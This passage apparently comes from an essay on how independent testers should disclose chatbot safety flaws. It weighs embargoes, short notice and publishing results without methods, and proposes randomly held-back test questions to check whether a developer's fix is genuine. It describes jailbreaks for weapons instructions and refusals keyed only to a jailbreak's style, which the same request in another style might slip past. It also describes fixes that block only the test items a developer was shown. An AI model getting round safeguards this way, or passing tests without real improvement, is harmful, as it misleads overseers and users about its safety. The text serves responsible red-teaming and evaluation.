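Retests of newer chatbots have similar limits. OpenAI reported better results when it reran the requests from GAO's tests, but it had already seen them and graded the answers itself. CCDH found that GPT-5 gave more harmful answers than the model before it, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in the same month that CCDH published *Fake Friend*, so it had little time to respond to that report. The most encouraging recent case is the flaw in how companies protect a model's hidden reasoning, which remained after a public disclosure but was fixed after a detailed private report. Companies may need a clear account of a flaw as much as pressure to fix it.

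Testers could check whether a fix is genuine by splitting their questions at random before they contact the developer. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers to 60% of a tester's 200 questions. The tester sends the developer 100 of the questions and keeps the other 100. If the harmful share later falls to 10% in both sets, the developer has made a real improvement, at least for questions of that kind. If it falls to 10% for the questions the developer saw but only to 55% for the rest, the developer has mostly blocked the questions it was shown. The split has to be random because the questions the tester kept might otherwise be harder to fix.

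In the Gender Shades retest, Raji and Buolamwini used photographs they had not given to the companies or the public, so no company could have trained its system to recognize those particular faces. This made the improvement they measured much more convincing than a company's success on questions it had already seen.

Holding back dangerous prompts is harmful because the developer cannot repair what it does not know about. A tester with several jailbreaks for weapons instructions should therefore send all of them immediately, and can then write new variants to check the repair. For questions about elections or dieting, holding back half the examples for a few weeks does much less harm, and the developer can learn the pattern from the other half.

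A developer could also teach a chatbot to recognize the style of a jailbreak without making it any better at recognizing a harmful request. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a standard test from a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, predicts that developers will make more use of refusals based on style, and says these may improve resistance to jailbreaks with little loss of useful abilities. Future work may measure separately whether a chatbot refuses because of the jailbreak's style or because of the harmful request inside it. That would help testers, because a chatbot that reacts only to the style might still answer the same request in a different style.

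### Compromises between silence and surprise

Testers can compromise between a long embargo and no warning by giving short notice, publishing their results without the methods, or reserving long notice for the most dangerous findings.

A short deadline suits flaws that people already encounter. In the model, where such a flaw leads to 50 harmful uses a day, a two-day right of reply before publication adds 100 harmful uses, and a week adds 350 if the developer does nothing. That may be acceptable to find out whether the test used the wrong version or a reviewer misread an answer. A 60-day wait would add 3,000 if the developer did nothing, which is much harder to justify.

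An election can also determine when to publish. If AlgorithmWatch had waited 45 days after writing to Microsoft in early October, it would have published after all three elections, too late to warn voters. It could have written on August 21, when Bing Chat was already naming outdated candidates, and the 45 days would have ended on October 5, three days before the German votes. But Microsoft could then have changed the chatbot during the study, and the groups would no longer have been measuring what voters normally saw. They might have done better to report a few serious errors early, leave the questions that produced them out of the main results, and continue testing with the others.

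Publishing results without the method can put public pressure on a developer without giving attackers the prompt. If the little-known jailbreak in the model stayed at two uses a day and publicity still produced a fix in 10 days, there would be 20 harmful uses. Even if the news led others to search for the method and use rose to 10 a day, the total would be 100, slightly less than the 120 under private notice. This works only if the developer receives the full prompt by the day of publication, because it needs the prompt to fix the problem.

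MLCommons similarly publishes overall results from its benchmark and gives authorized reviewers and researchers controlled access to more detailed evidence. It treats each release as permanent, because a published result can't be recalled, and considers the worst realistic harm that could follow. That test is sensible for a working attack prompt but less useful for an overall failure rate. Someone determined to imagine a misuse of the rate can nearly always think of one, and keeping buyers ignorant of it also does permanent harm.

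If testers withhold their method, readers must trust them, as they must with GAO's results. Controlled access helps only if some of the people who get it have no stake in the result, and if those with access may publish their disagreements. If only the developer receives the prompts, it could announce that it had failed to reproduce the finding, and nobody else could check.

Reserving notification for dangerous capabilities would save effort on both sides, since no company needs an embargo for every wrong date or biased joke. But testers would need a clear definition of "dangerous". A chatbot that gives a teenager a starvation diet is dangerous, but keeping that finding secret protects nobody. A better test is whether publication would let someone do serious harm that they could not easily do already. If it would, the developer should be told first and given a fixed period to respond, and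 the prompt should stay private for as long as it still works. Otherwise, a few days to comment are usually enough.

Owiredu-Ashley used novelty to decide whether to notify anyone about *ADVERSA*, which is a poor substitute for that question. But a tester may misjudge the danger. Someone who knows little chemistry could mistake a worthless recipe for a serious one, or overlook the single correct detail that would alarm a chemist. In doubtful cases it is safer to send the developer the full answer privately and wait a few weeks, provided the tester sets the publication date at the start.
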